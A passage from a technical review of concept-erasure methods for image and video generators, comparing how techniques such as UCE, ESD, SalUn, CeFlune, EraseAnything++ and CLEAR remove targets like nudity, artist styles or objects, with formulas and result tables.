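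Each patch can receive information from every word and every other patch, as in a U-Net. But the words can also receive information from the patches, so the vector for "horse" changes from block to block.

This removes much of the advantage of working on the text signal, because the vector for "Van Gogh" is now independent of the picture only at the transformer's input. In later layers it depends on the seed and the denoising step, as image activations do, so an edit fitted to the original vector may not work there.

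The text encoders have also changed. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EraseAnything++* that Flux uses T5, whose vectors represent whole sentences more than single words. This makes similarity between vectors less useful for finding concepts that an edit should protect, so their method uses a language model to choose them.

Fan and colleagues report that older methods carry over poorly to Flux. They show example pictures for the prompt "nudity" after ESD, Concept Ablation and a third method, EAP, with bars covering what the edits left behind. Li and colleagues provide numbers for a similar comparison. They ran several methods on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3, with the same six targets as in their main tests of CeFlune. The table gives the share of images in which a detector didn't find the target, and the CLIP score on everyday captions:

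| Method | Target absent, SD 1.4 | CLIP, SD 1.4 | Target absent, SD 3 | CLIP, SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 14.2% | 25.75 | 31.4% | 25.37 |
| UCE | 68.7% | 25.65 | 35.1% | 25.36 |
| ESD | 86.0% | 24.99 | 95.8% | 21.36 |
| ConceptPrune | 88.2% | 25.56 | 97.8% | 15.16 |
| SalUn | 86.7% | 25.50 | 92.8% | 25.82 |
| CeFlune | 96.8% | 24.57 | 96.8% | 24.83 |

UCE has almost no effect on Stable Diffusion 3, as one would expect if the text vectors change inside the network. ConceptPrune removes nearly every target, but the pictures no longer match their captions, so the weights it deletes evidently matter for much more than the target. Li and colleagues adapted these older methods to Stable Diffusion 3 themselves, and a better adaptation might improve the results of either one.

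SalUn and CeFlune work well on both models. Each searches the new model for a set of weights to retrain. ESD, which retrains a set chosen in advance, does more damage on Stable Diffusion 3, especially with Van Gogh's style, where the CLIP score fell to 14.54. This suggests that the search is worth repeating for each model. But Li and colleagues don't report a test with randomly chosen modules on Stable Diffusion 3, and on version 1.4, retraining random modules already removed most of the target.

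The transformer architecture itself also doesn't seem to be the obstacle. CeFlune's removal rate was 93.2% on Flux, a transformer, but only 76.8% on Stable Diffusion 2 and 74.6% on SDXL, both U-Nets. For this method, removal rates can differ more between two models with similar architectures than between a U-Net and a transformer.

### Removal without a search for the place

EraseAnything++ limits damage without first finding where the concept is. It trains small LoRA adapters with two losses, $L_e$ for removing the target and $L_p$ for preserving other concepts, and combines their gradients into one update direction:

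$$d=\nabla L_e+\lambda\nabla L_p,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{-\nabla L_p\cdot\nabla L_e-\varepsilon}{\lVert\nabla L_p\rVert^2}\right)$$

Each training step moves the weights against $d$. If removal barely conflicts with preservation, $\lambda$ is zero and the program follows the removal gradient. Otherwise, it reduces the conflict to a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For example, with $\nabla L_e=(1,-1)$, $\nabla L_p=(0,1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the update becomes $(1,-0.2)$. This keeps the part that helps removal without affecting the other concepts and removes most of the part that harms them. In practice, the program approximates $\lambda$ to avoid computing both gradients at every step.

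This approach can work even if the target and the other concepts share every layer, so its success would not be evidence that concepts are localised. But the training also includes a penalty on attention maps, which keeps part of that assumption because it relies on joint attention still linking a concept's words to particular regions of the picture.

In video, the concept must be absent from every frame. Fan and colleagues first remove it from a few reference frames, then extend the removal to the rest. According to their paper, an earlier method, T2VUnlearning, often removes the main subject along with the target, while another, VideoEraser, tends to produce videos with almost no motion.

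### Searching for the right depth in a video model

Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, argue that each concept separates best from others at a particular depth. They tested this on two video generators, Wan2.2-5B and CogVideoX-2B. Their method, CLEAR, looks for that depth among the layers of the T5 text encoder and leaves the video transformer unchanged.

CLEAR trains an SAE and chooses one of the encoder's 24 blocks at the same time. It uses pairs of prompts such as "a stunt performer with a parachute over a desert landscape" and the same description without the parachute. Each feature $i$ gets a weight that is lower the more active the feature is on the prompts without the target:

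$$m_i=1-\frac{f_i^{\text{neg}}}{\max_k f_k^{\text{neg}}}$$

Let $S_{\text{spec}}$ be the total activity after multiplying each feature by $m_i$, and $S_{\text{shared}}$ the total after multiplying it by $1-m_i$. Training gives each block a preference score and adjusts the scores to reduce

$$L_{\text{con}}=\log\!\left(1+\frac{S_{\text{shared}}}{S_{\text{spec}}}\right)$$

This favours blocks where activity specific to the concept dominates. When a user asks for a video, the program subtracts the weighted features at the chosen block:

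$$h'=h-\gamma\,W_{\text{dec}}(f\odot m)$$

where $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds the feature directions and $\gamma$ sets the strength.

Only the most active shared features get much protection from the weights. A feature whose activity on the prompts without a parachute is a tenth of the maximum still gets a weight of 0.9, so the program subtracts almost all of it.

CLEAR removes objects well. Across ten kinds of object in Wan2.2-5B, the share of frames showing the target fell from 61.8% to 12.8%, compared with 24.5% for T2VUnlearning. In CogVideoX-2B it fell from 56.2% to 7.1%. The evidence that it finds the right depth is weaker. The table compares its choices with those of a manual search that tried every fourth block:

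| Target | CLEAR's block | Frames with target | Best block in manual search | Frames with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer | 2 | 4.8% | 12 | 0.0% |
| Parachute | 6 | 18.4% | 8 | 15.8% |
| Nudity | 18 | 10.9% | 16 | 4.2% |

Suppressing the activation pattern for springer spaniels works at either block 2 or block 12. This is unsurprising because each transformer block adds its output to its input, so information about a dog can remain available from one block to the other. Even if suppression works at one block, other blocks may also represent the concept.

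Xie and colleagues also tested the intervention at every second block to remove nudity. At each depth from block 2 to block 16, between 1.5% and 11.2% of frames still showed nudity, compared with 67.3% without intervention. Block 18, the block CLEAR uses, left the most, at 32.9%, but its videos still resembled their prompts. Their similarity score, multiplied by 100, was 19.31, compared with between 4.97 and 10.97 at the shallower blocks and 23.12 for the unmodified model. Nudity can thus be removed almost anywhere in the encoder, and depth seems to affect mainly how much other content is lost.

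Even this advantage depends on the intervention strength $\gamma$. In a separate test of CLEAR's nudity setting, raising $\gamma$ from 10 to 12 reduced the share of frames with nudity from 11.1% to 3.2% but lowered the similarity score from 17.54 to 9.33, about the same result as at block 16. A fair comparison of depths would tune $\gamma$ separately for each block, since a weaker intervention at a shallow block might also preserve more of the prompt.

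Acting at two blocks left nudity in 30.1% of frames, compared with 11.1% when acting at one. Xie and colleagues attribute this to interference between the interventions. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each block holds part of the concept and that suppressing more parts removes more of it.

They also tried subtracting the average difference between activations for the paired prompts, a simple alternative to an SAE that SNCE's results had not ruled out. Nudity remained in 24.5% of frames, more than with CLEAR at full strength, but the similarity score was higher, at 19.86. CLEAR with $\gamma=8$ did worse on both measures, leaving nudity in 28.4% of frames and scoring 19.43 for similarity, although its videos scored slightly higher for visual appeal. So at this level of removal, the SAE has no clear advantage over a simple average.

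### A place and time for each concept and model

The timing results in U-Nets fit fairly well with a weaker locality assumption, in which a concept's set of activations may also depend on the model and the denoising step. The order of sensitive content, objects and styles holds in two models, and suppressing nudity early works much better than suppressing it late. A developer could reasonably start with that schedule on another U-Net. It is unknown whether the schedule carries over to Flux or a video transformer, but Bandara and colleagues' experiment with separate windows of steps would be easy to adapt to test this.

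The results on layer choice support the more limited claim that some layers are easier to edit than others. The patch replacement experiment on SDXL-Turbo suggests that this choice can still determine whether a method works at all, since overwriting a horse's patches in one late block left the horse in the picture. But a layer that is easy to edit may not contain the whole concept, and no search here reliably finds the best layer. For all three targets, editing the block picked by CLEAR's separability score removed less than editing the manually chosen one, so the score is useful for narrowing the search but is a poor substitute for testing the finished videos.
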